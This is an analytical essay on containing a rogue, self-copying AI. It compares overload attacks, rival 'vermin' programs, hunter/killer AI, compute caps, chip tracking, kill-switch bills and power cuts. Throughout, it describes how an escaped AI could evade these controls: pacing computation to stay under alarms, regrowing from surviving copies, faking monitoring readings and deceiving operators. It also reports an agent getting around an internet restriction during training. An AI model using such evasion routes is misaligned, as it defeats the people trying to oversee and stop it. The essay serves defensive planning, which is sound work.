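Copies that make further copies could in principle grow much faster than any of these figures suggest. Suppose every copy makes one attempt an hour. If a third of the attempts succeed, as for Qwen3.6-27B in the tests, one copy becomes about 2.4 after three hours and about 1,000 after a day. If only 6% succeed, one copy becomes about four after a day. Air and colleagues measured rates of 19%, 9% and 6% when the larger Qwen model attacked three targets in turn, so the outcome could easily depend on how difficult the targets are. The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of suitable servers and defenders who do nothing, and neither assumption would hold for long.

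Attackers can usually add load faster than an AI can add machines. A botnet can begin sending requests within seconds, while a new copy of the AI takes at least half an hour to set up, even under favourable conditions. An AI that starts with little spare capacity and can't refuse the work would struggle at first. The load might also slow its search for new machines, because finding a server and installing a copy take compute, but the AI could avoid this by giving those tasks priority. After a day or two, the AI might gain the advantage if its copies kept spreading and its opponents had to pay for every increase in load.

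The most useful missing measurement is the time between an AI's first attempt to obtain a machine and that machine's first useful result, while defenders try to stop the AI. Air and colleagues came close to measuring this, but nobody was defending their servers and the original model was under no load. A better trial on a closed network would subject the agent to a growing overload, make it look for machines whose locations it doesn't know, and let a security team respond. It should record completed work per minute as well as the number of copies, because copies that can't find tasks or communicate don't increase the work completed.

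Some of the evidence could come from cloud providers' existing records of how long new customers wait for a first GPU, how many GPUs they can get on the first day, and how often identity checks stop false accounts. Security researchers could also estimate how many reachable servers have enough GPU memory to run a given model. If new customers could get only a few GPUs on the first day and vulnerable servers were rare, an AI would have to rely mostly on the compute it held before the attack. If it could add hundreds of machines within an hour, an overload would have to succeed almost at once.

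## Whether rival programs could starve an AI that has already spread

An AI that runs on thousands of machines in many countries has no single entry point to flood. Its opponents could still get other programs to run on those machines and use up the processor time and memory it needs. Vermeer considers this in his November 2025 RAND paper, along with a second kind of program that would delete the AI.

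### Digital vermin

Vermeer credits the idea of digital vermin to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms that "went feral" and jumped from simulations into real computers. Vermeer adapts them as a weapon. He treats the world's computers as an ecosystem that the rogue AI is quickly taking over, and the vermin as an invasive pest that people release to compete for the same resources. He likens them to a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes until the machine can barely work. He also likens them to cryptojacking, in which a hidden program mines cryptocurrency on someone else's computer, though vermin would run useless calculations instead.

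The vermin would need to break into new systems and keep running on them. Vermeer thinks this is a reasonable assumption because the rogue AI would presumably already be able to do the same, but its opponents might not have that skill. He also notes that the plan fails if the AI has protected its machines against the vermin. An AI that broke in through a security flaw would have good reason to fix the flaw afterward.

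The rival programs would also have to modify themselves fast enough to survive in unfamiliar systems and compete with the AI. Vermeer is unsure whether they could, since a sufficiently capable AI might overcome their adaptations and wipe them out. This looks like the weakest part of the proposal, because a program simple enough for people to trust would probably be easy for the AI to recognise.

Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch but regards it as optional, because stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards and because the AI might use the switch first.

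### Slower, but still running

If rival programs take 90% of the processor time on every machine the AI uses, the AI runs at one-tenth of its normal speed, and a one-hour job takes ten hours. Its weights, logs and plans are still there, and it returns to full speed as soon as the rival programs are gone.

The vermin would have to reach nearly all the machines to have that much effect. If the AI can divide its work freely among equal machines, the figures are:

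| Share of machines with vermin | AI's remaining capacity | Time for a one-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 19% | 5.3 hours |
| 99% | 10.9% | 9.2 hours |
| 100% | 10% | 10 hours |

A model split across several machines is more vulnerable, because every token has to pass through all of them. If one of three equal machines slows tenfold, each token takes four times as long, ignoring network time.

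Operating systems normally divide processor time among the processes that are ready to run. If the AI has one busy process and rival programs have nine of equal priority, the rivals get 90% of the time. The AI could then start 80 more processes and get 90% itself, and the rivals could respond by starting more of their own. This contest matters only if neither side controls the operating system. If the AI does, it can end the rival processes or let them run only when it has nothing to do. Rivals that control the operating system can end the AI's processes instead of starving them.

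So starvation is useful in the fairly narrow case where both programs run as ordinary users of the same machine. An AI on a rented or stolen account might be in that position, but not one that had taken full control of its servers, as Claude Opus 4 did in the self-replication tests.

### Taking memory instead of time

A program can keep making progress with very little processor time, but a model needs a minimum amount of memory to run at all. When the 70-billion-weight model described earlier runs on two H100 chips with 160 gigabytes of memory between them, its weights fill 140 gigabytes. The remaining 20 gigabytes hold the key-value cache, enough for about 61,000 tokens of conversation.

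A rival program that held 10 gigabytes, or 6% of the total, would halve the space for conversations. If it held 20 gigabytes, or 12.5%, the AI would have no room for a cache and couldn't run normally. Taking 12.5% of processor time would only slow the AI by the same percentage. The AI could respond by compressing its weights or moving some of them to the computer's ordinary memory, but this would reduce its quality or speed.

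A rival program can't easily take memory that another program already holds. Software that serves language models usually reserves most of a GPU's memory when it starts, so rival programs that arrived later would have little left to use. They would do better on machines that the AI hasn't reached yet, or at the moment when it restarts. Because few reachable servers have enough GPU memory for a large model, occupying those servers early could slow the AI's spread. The servers' owners could do this more safely by reserving the memory themselves, without any self-copying program.

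When ordinary memory runs out, Linux usually ends one program to free some. It tends to pick a large one, which might be the AI, but the AI could then restart from its log.

Filling a disk does less immediate harm, because a model already loaded into memory can keep running. A full disk might prevent the AI from saving a new copy of its weights or writing the log it would need to recover from a crash. But if the AI controlled the machine, it could delete files to free space.

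### Programs that delete the AI

Vermeer's alternative to vermin is hunter/killer AI, which would search for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. It too would have to break into systems and stay there. It would also need to be strong enough to disrupt, contain or delete an adaptable opponent with a lot of compute, and it would have to remain under human control or share human aims.

Vermeer suspects this strength and control may be incompatible. A hunter that had to wait for human approval might lose to an AI that didn't, but a hunter that could act without approval could become a second rogue AI. He suggests that other AI systems might supervise the hunter, but notes that this supervision could make it too weak to win.

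The defenders' large data centres might make up for that weakness, if more compute makes a hunter more capable. Defenders could use the compute to study captured copies, look for flaws in the AI's defences and plan many searches at once. Vermin would gain much less from the extra compute, since they use the processor time of the machines they invade.

Hunters would also have to delete copies faster than the AI makes them. At the faster growth rate imagined earlier, where a third of hourly copying attempts succeed, hunters must delete more than a quarter of the copies every hour to reduce their number. If vermin slowed the copying tenfold, hunters would need to delete only about 3% an hour. That is the best case for using both programs together, and it is generous, because copying a large model depends heavily on the network and vermin would slow any hunters running on the same machines.

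Even thorough hunters would probably miss some copies. If they had a 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, about ten would survive. The survivors' recovery may depend on whether they work together. In the model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a population of collaborating agents has a critical size, above which it gains members faster than it loses them. Hunters that pushed the population below that size might not have to find every copy. Without collaboration, growth in the model depends on how capable each agent is, so deleting most of the population would only delay its regrowth. A file of weights that nobody is running could also survive the hunt and be run again later.

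### A second program out of control

Under the same model, releasing vermin could be dangerous. If they cooperated, a small trial population might die out harmlessly while a larger one grew without limit. *Ecology of AI Agents* therefore warns that tests on small populations can't establish safety, and recommends deploying larger populations gradually while estimating the critical size. People facing an imminent catastrophe would have little time to do this.

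A kill switch may not work in programs that rewrite themselves. Some copies could lose the switch through a chance modification, and those copies would remain after someone used it.

In August 2003, someone released Welchia, a self-copying program designed to delete another, the Blaster worm, from Windows computers and install Microsoft's repair for the flaw that both programs used. Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but its search for more machines produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one used by the US Navy. Removing a rogue AI this way would be much harder because, unlike Blaster, it could adapt and resist removal.

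Vermin would also take resources from every other program on the machines they entered. Suppose a hospital's record system receives 30 requests per second and can answer 100. If vermin take 90% of the processor time, the system can answer only 10 per second, and after an hour 72,000 requests are waiting. An AI working on a plan with no deadline would just take longer on the same machine. Software that controls power grids or routes emergency calls often can't tolerate such delays, so vermin could do more damage to these services than to the AI.

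Vermeer expects AI tools to damage infrastructure less than his other options would. That seems right for a hunter that deletes only the rogue AI, but it is less certain for vermin. Vermin would do less harm if they ran only where the AI was running, but then they would have to detect it, which is already a large part of what a hunter has to do.

### Compared with a pulse or an internet shutdown

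Vermeer's other two options have different obstacles and dangers:

| Measure | Intended effect on the AI | Main obstacle | Main danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital vermin | Slows it | The AI may adapt faster | Vermin spread out of control |
| Hunter/killer AI | Deletes it | Strength may conflict with human control | The hunter becomes a second threat |
| Internet shutdown | Hinders copying and coordination | The internet has many alternative routes | Finance, public safety and other services fail |
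| Electromagnetic pulse | Damages its hardware | Buildings shield electronics to an uncertain degree | Power grids fail, and other countries may retaliate |

Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one nuclear explosion in space produces a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war.

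He thinks the most practical way to shut down the internet may be to target the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. If those servers were shut down, most name lookups would probably fail within a day. But a capable AI could keep working by storing the numerical addresses, so people would still have to remove it some other way.

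Vermeer prefers AI tools to these alternatives, but he rates the tools a little too highly, because engineers know a good deal about what limits a pulse or a shutdown, but nobody has built a hunter/killer AI and found out where it fails. He also suggests combining the measures, using AI tools first and then shutting down the internet to keep the AI from spreading again. The tools have to come first because they would need the same network to reach the AI.

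### Testing the two programs safely

Researchers could compare starving an AI with deleting it, without building anything that copies itself. They would put an agent with a fixed list of tasks on a closed network of perhaps 100 machines and install the rival programs by hand. One program would take a set share of processor time or memory. The other would try to find and delete the agent's processes and files. A mock hospital record system would run on the same machines to measure the harm to unrelated systems.

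The researchers would vary the share of machines with a rival program, and give the agent ordinary user rights in some runs and full control of the operating system in others. They would mainly measure tasks completed per hour, the number of copies left, the hospital system's response time, and how quickly the agent recovered after the rival programs were removed. If the rival programs slowed the agent only when it had ordinary rights, they would be of little use against an AI that had taken over its machines.

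This test wouldn't show which side adapts faster. A game called Core War offers a safer way to study that. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve Core War programs, which fight inside a virtual machine, each trying to crash the others and be the last one running. Later programs trained against all the earlier ones and became more robust in general, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. That gives some hope that defenders could prepare for an opponent they haven't met. But Core War normally gives each side equal turns on the processor, so it can't test whether one side could starve the other, and neither side has an operating system to seize.

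### What decision-makers lacked

Even a working rival program would be useless or harmful if the people in charge didn't know what they were fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. About 50 people took part in all, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers during a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

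In the first half, participants most needed reliable knowledge of who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for further moves around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could do both.

Digital vermin would make a mistake about attribution especially harmful. Vermin released during that first week would break into computers in other countries, which could easily take them for an American cyberattack. If a rogue AI turned out to be responsible, the United States might already have lost the cooperation it needed.

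In the second half, participants in every run wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, and backups for finance, food and health care. Both would be just as necessary if vermin caused the damage.

The exercise is better evidence about what officials would ask for than about what would work. Participants were told that the AI had already spread widely, and nobody tested a technical response. Vermeer is also one of the report's four authors, so it isn't independent support for his paper.

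Participants identified some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Both are easier to prepare in advance than a self-copying program, and easier to reverse. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) also recommends that AI developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

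## Whether limits on computing power work better than overload

Rival programs have to compete with an AI on machines it already uses. A limit on compute, if people set it early enough, would keep the AI from getting those machines. People can limit compute directly, by giving the AI less hardware, or indirectly, by controlling who gets chips and electricity.

### Running an AI on less hardware

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises Bostrom's "stunting" as running an AI on inferior hardware or with inferior data. Weaker hardware makes each step slower or forces the developer to use a smaller model. Poorer data leaves the AI knowing less, perhaps even about the people guarding it. Bostrom warned that the right amount of stunting is hard to find, because an AI under mild limits may work out how to escape them and one under severe limits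 is useless.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity*, suggest restricting an AI's computing power and memory to match human abilities. But computers and people are good at different things, so no single hardware limit would bring an AI to human level at everything. A chip slow enough to write at a person's pace still does arithmetic billions of times faster than any person.

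*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 ways of confining an AI, several of which concern compute. Turchin proposes an alarm that goes off whenever the AI uses more than a fixed amount of time, energy or calculation on a problem. An AI that secretly tried to improve itself might trip the alarm, because building a model of itself would, he estimates, more than double its computation. But the AI could avoid the alarm by spreading the work over time. Suppose the alarm goes off at 10% above normal use, and the secret project needs as much computation as the AI normally does in a day. By staying at 5% above normal, the AI would finish in 20 days without setting off the alarm.

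Turchin would also leave little spare hardware within the AI's reach. If the AI already fills the memory of its computer, it has no room to build an improved version of itself. Limiting spare hardware would also make the AI easier to overload, so the two methods can work together. In the earlier example, the AI's own tasks took up 90 of its 100 units of capacity. A cap of 95 units would halve the extra load that attackers need.

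A more ambitious idea is to run an AI that needs such a large machine that it could not run anywhere else. Turchin's example is Summit, an American supercomputer that could do 3 billion billion operations per second on AI work. About 3,000 H100s can do the same, so Colossus 1, with its 220,000 GPUs, would have more than 70 times Summit's computing power. Even if no other machine can run the AI today, many may be able to within a few years.

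Turchin also suggests making the program enormous. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) would take about three months to send at 1,000 megabits per second, whereas a 70-billion-weight model of 140 gigabytes would take 19 minutes. He concedes that the AI might compress itself, but expects this to take time and be visible from outside.

His most useful suggestion may be a power supply that turns itself off unless people confirm every hour that it should stay on. An AI that cut off its operators' communications would then lose power without anyone giving an order. But if people missed one confirmation in 10,000, the system would shut down by mistake nearly once a year.

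Turchin hopes that combining many measures will make up for the weakness of each. Four independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in 10,000. But an AI able to defeat one layer may be good at defeating the others. If an AI that beat the first layer had an even chance of defeating each of the others, all four would fail about once in 80. Turchin acknowledges a similar objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and thinks the measures might contain an AI of roughly human level, but not a superintelligence.

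### What a proof about containment leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program will harm people. If a perfect harm-checker existed, someone could take any program T and write a new one that runs T in isolation and does something harmful when T finishes. The new program harms people only if T finishes, so checking it for harm would also show whether T finishes. Turing proved that no general method can determine this, so a perfect harm-checker can't exist.

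"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" concludes that strict containment is impossible to compute. Containment here means a control strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise.

A compute cap stops any program that uses up its allowance, harmful or not, just as a time limit stops an endless task. The cap therefore doesn't need to predict harm. The proof also concerns an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time, which no real machine has.

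A cap on computing power might still be high enough for an AI to do harm, so people would have to judge how capable a given amount of compute could make it. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods can help with such judgements, but say their error rate never reaches zero.

### Keeping track of chips

A cap on one AI's computing power doesn't limit machines outside its developer's control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips somewhat like the material for nuclear weapons. Governments would license sales, track the chips' locations, and require features that could disable a chip if someone moved it to an unapproved place.

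A chip can help prove its location by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can make the chip look farther away but not nearer. The chip also needs a secret key that its owner can't copy; otherwise another device could answer in its place.

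In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's trade association called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and he cosponsors the bill, but Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in December the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use software that can track its processors.

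The bill, the Chip Security Act, was close to becoming law in December 2026. A House committee had passed it 42–0 in March, in a version that didn't require companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes this version as light regulation. By December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland writes that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

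*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the March text, which gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed "periodic" inspections that an owner might be able to predict and prepare for. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection to predictable inspections is sound.

Smugglers have moved enough chips to weaken limits on computing power. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, citing Senator Mike Rounds's office, reports at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. If a chip costs $30,000, $100 million buys more than 3,300, enough to run about 1,650 copies of a 70-billion-weight model. Rounds's bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also mentions allegations that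 Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China.

But Congress designed the Chip Security Act to stop smuggling, and it would do much less against a rogue AI. The March text covers chips that go to foreign countries or move within them, so it leaves out chips that stay in the United States. More importantly, no one can tell from a chip's location what it is running. An AI could rent a properly registered GPU, or break into one, without moving it. To detect that, someone would also have to check who the customer is or what the chip is running.

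### Who may switch off a data centre

Several governments have considered powers to shut down AI systems, but by late 2026 the main American, British and Australian proposals had not become law.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in late November. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, are offered to others, and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. It would probably not cover an open-weight model running on stolen servers.

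The bill's 15-day deadline for companies to report incidents is also poorly suited to an emergency, because the agents in the self-replication tests copied themselves in under an hour. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but that breach might not count as an incident under the bill because it began during a structured test of an unreleased model.

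Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), thinks officials probably wouldn't use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also fears that companies would do only what the rules required instead of competing on safety. His doubt about speed seems stronger than his general case against a mandate, since a company can't obey an urgent order if it hasn't built the means to.

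In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened a catastrophe. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. They would also get as much notice as possible and could challenge a decision in the High Court. These safeguards would protect operators against misuse of the power, but an AI that reads the operator's email might also learn of the shutdown in advance.

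The British government rejected a kill switch for dangerous AI in September 2026, arguing that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC). That is a good objection to relying on one country's switch, but not to having one, because some of the machines running a dangerous model might be in Britain.

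British politicians wanted to add the switch to a bill that will bring many data centres under cyber-security rules. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* puts the threshold at one megawatt of computing equipment for most sites, and ten megawatts for those that serve only their owner. A one-megawatt site holds about 700 GPUs at the 1.4 kilowatts per GPU estimated for Colossus 1. A site just below one megawatt could therefore run about 350 copies of a 70-billion-weight model.

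An Australian bill would impose a shutdown requirement on advanced AI and halt new AI data centres. The Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026) reports that the bill would not automatically stop existing sites, and that parliament had not scheduled further debate on it.

### Cutting the power in practice

Even a government that wanted to cut an AI's power might not be able to do it quickly. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do so quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would most likely have to go to court.

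Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on machines that people can identify. In their example, a medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The model breaks into hundreds of organisations and sends the firm false logs. Its original developer can't stop it because the licence gives the developer no control over the firm's machines.

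One proposal ranks disconnecting the grid as the last of six steps, after detection, revoking the agent's access, shutting down the model, closing the facility and cutting its network links. Each earlier step is more precise. But the steps could all fail for the same reason, since a capable AI could deceive its operators about what it was doing and use credentials nobody knew it had.

Cutting a data centre's grid connection may not turn off its machines. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. If generators lasted a day and the network stayed up, an agent with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could send out seven complete copies of a 140-gigabyte model. It would therefore be better to cut the network first, and someone would need to be on site to stop the generators.

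The size of the largest data centres makes them easy to find but expensive to stop. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That would power about 676,000 GPUs at 1.4 kilowatts each. At the rental prices Air and colleagues gave, $2.50 to $4 an hour for each chip, shutting it down for a day would waste $41 million to $65 million of computing. The customers' losses could be much larger. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software executive, argues that a broad shutdown would halt everything else on the same infrastructure and that revoking one agent's access is better.

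A single copy is much harder to find, because two H100s draw only about 2.8 kilowatts at the same rate, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so an AI could run at many more sites than could have produced it. They also accept that cutting power is unlikely to work if the AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order.

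### Sabotage as a way to enforce limits

Governments can't order a data centre in a rival country to close, but they could threaten to damage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter each state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this deterrence already exists to some extent, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage.

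Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, questioned in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. One good reason for doubt is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a training run that is about to produce a dangerous AI may look much like the one before it. A state that waits for proof could act too late, but acting on suspicion could start a war over an ordinary commercial project. The threat also doesn't deter a government that believes its project is safe or expects its rivals to hesitate.

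Sabotage also targets projects on the scale of Colossus 2. It might delay the training of a dangerous AI, which could be its main value. Once the AI exists and runs on thousands of small machines in many countries, including the saboteurs' own, the saboteurs have no project left to threaten. The threat of losing any one machine may not deter the AI.

### A fixed cap and better software

Even if governments agree on a cap on computing power and enforce it, the cap will weaken as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. Two companion bills in the US Congress would pause development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists. Both remain in committee, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). If an H100 chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 of them would reach that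 limit in about a month.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly falls of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Other estimates are higher, and the table includes sixfold and sixteenfold yearly rates to show how much the results depend on the rate.

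| Yearly fall in the training compute needed | What a fixed cap buys after two years | H100s needed to match, in a month, what took 10,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times as much | about 1,100 |
| 6-fold | 36 times as much | about 280 |
| 16-fold | 256 times as much | about 40 |

At the lowest of these rates, regulators could still enforce the cap after two years by looking for large data centres. At the highest, 40 GPUs would fit in five ordinary servers, so regulators would have to inspect a great many buildings.

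The estimates may exaggerate the problem for small systems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain came from methods that help more as models grow, and that progress for small models had been far slower. If so, a low cap would stay effective longer than the table suggests, but the next improvement may not follow the same pattern.

To keep AI ability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap as fast as methods improved. That would be politically difficult, because each cut would forbid training that had previously been legal. Regulators should also state the cap in operations instead of chips, since a limit on chips would allow more computation with each faster generation.

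These figures apply to training, and a training cap doesn't stop anyone from running a model that already exists. A rogue AI that has its own weights needs computing power only to run them. A model with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion operations per token, so 10^25 operations, the amount that reaches the training cap, could produce about 70 trillion tokens.

A separate limit on inference would reduce how many copies of an AI could run and how fast, but it wouldn't make the weights less capable. Inference is also becoming more efficient, and a gain as large as vLLM's would offset a cut in computing power of at least half. Developers can also get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer, so a cap on training alone would leave them another way to improve its performance.

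### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the clearest recent evidence that an operator can stop work on machines it controls, even under commercial pressure. In August it paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which they could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India (2026).

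The pauses provide little evidence about whether an AI could be stopped after it had left its developer's machines. OpenAI knew where the work was running, and its staff had the authority and passwords to stop it. Nobody had to find a hidden copy, persuade a foreign data centre or get a court order. There is also no sign that the models tried to prevent the pauses, so OpenAI's controls were not tested against a model that resisted.

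Even a perfect off switch would also have been no use until OpenAI knew it needed one, and OpenAI was slow to find out. Its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that they had probably been responsible.

### Caps and overload compared

The two approaches differ most before an AI has spread:

| | Overload | Compute cap or shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | While someone supplies the load, or somewhat longer if the server jams | While people enforce the limit |
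| Harm to others | Slows services that share the AI's servers or network | A cap delays lawful research, and a shutdown stops every customer at the site |
| What the AI has to do | Accept the work | Nothing, if people control the hardware |
| After the AI has spread | Attackers must reach every site with enough load | Authorities must find and control every site |

Caps on computing power are easier to sustain than an overload, which needs constant traffic. But a machine left idle by a cap keeps costing its owner money, so the owner has a growing reason to turn it back on.

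The difference in collateral damage between limits and overload is less clear. A small flood against one agent's servers could do less harm than closing a data centre full of hospital and bank systems, but shutting down the right account would do less harm than either. The comparison depends on how precisely people can identify the AI, and anyone who can aim a flood at it accurately could often revoke its access instead.

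The greatest advantage of a cap on computing power is that it works without the AI's compliance. However, it depends on the people who control the AI's chips and electricity, and the AI can influence them by deceiving them, offering them money or making a shutdown look too dangerous.

Once the AI has spread, both approaches face the problem that surviving copies can replace the ones shut down. Suppose it has 1,000 copies and authorities shut down 90% of them at once. The other 100 continue at full speed. If a third of hourly copying attempts succeeded, as in the earlier example, the AI would be back to 1,000 copies in about eight hours, provided it could find enough servers. At the slower rate of 6%, it would take about 40 hours. A cap on new hardware could stop this regrowth even if it came too late to prevent the initial spread. Overloading the remaining copies might also delay regrowth,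 but only if people knew where they were.

### Evidence that a cap holds

Inspections would be needed to show that a cap on computing power is being followed. Inspectors could start by comparing a random sample of chips with the records, without warning. If 1% of the chips were missing, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% were missing, checking 300 would give a 26% chance, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 to reach 95%. In a stock of a million chips, 0.1% is 1,000 chips, enough for 500 copies of a 70-billion-weight model.

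Data centres could hold shutdown drills that include the generators and the network, after moving other customers' essential work elsewhere. The drill should measure the time from the first warning, not just from the shutdown order, until the last chip loses power. A site that took six hours would offer little protection against an agent that could copy itself in one hour. In some drills, the monitoring system should show falsely reassuring readings to the people giving the order, since an AI that wanted to keep running might fake such readings.

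Authorized testers should also try to evade the cap, for example by splitting a large training job among many accounts and companies so that no single part reaches the limit. Regulators would learn more from how many attempts they caught than from how many firms reported complying.

It is hardest to get evidence on whether the cap is still low enough. Each year, researchers could train the best model they can within the cap, under close security, and measure what it can do. They would also need to test it with much longer reasoning time and with several copies working together, because an escaped AI wouldn't be limited to the test's inference budget. If scores on dangerous tasks rose from one year to the next, regulators would have to lower the cap, even if every chip was where it should be.
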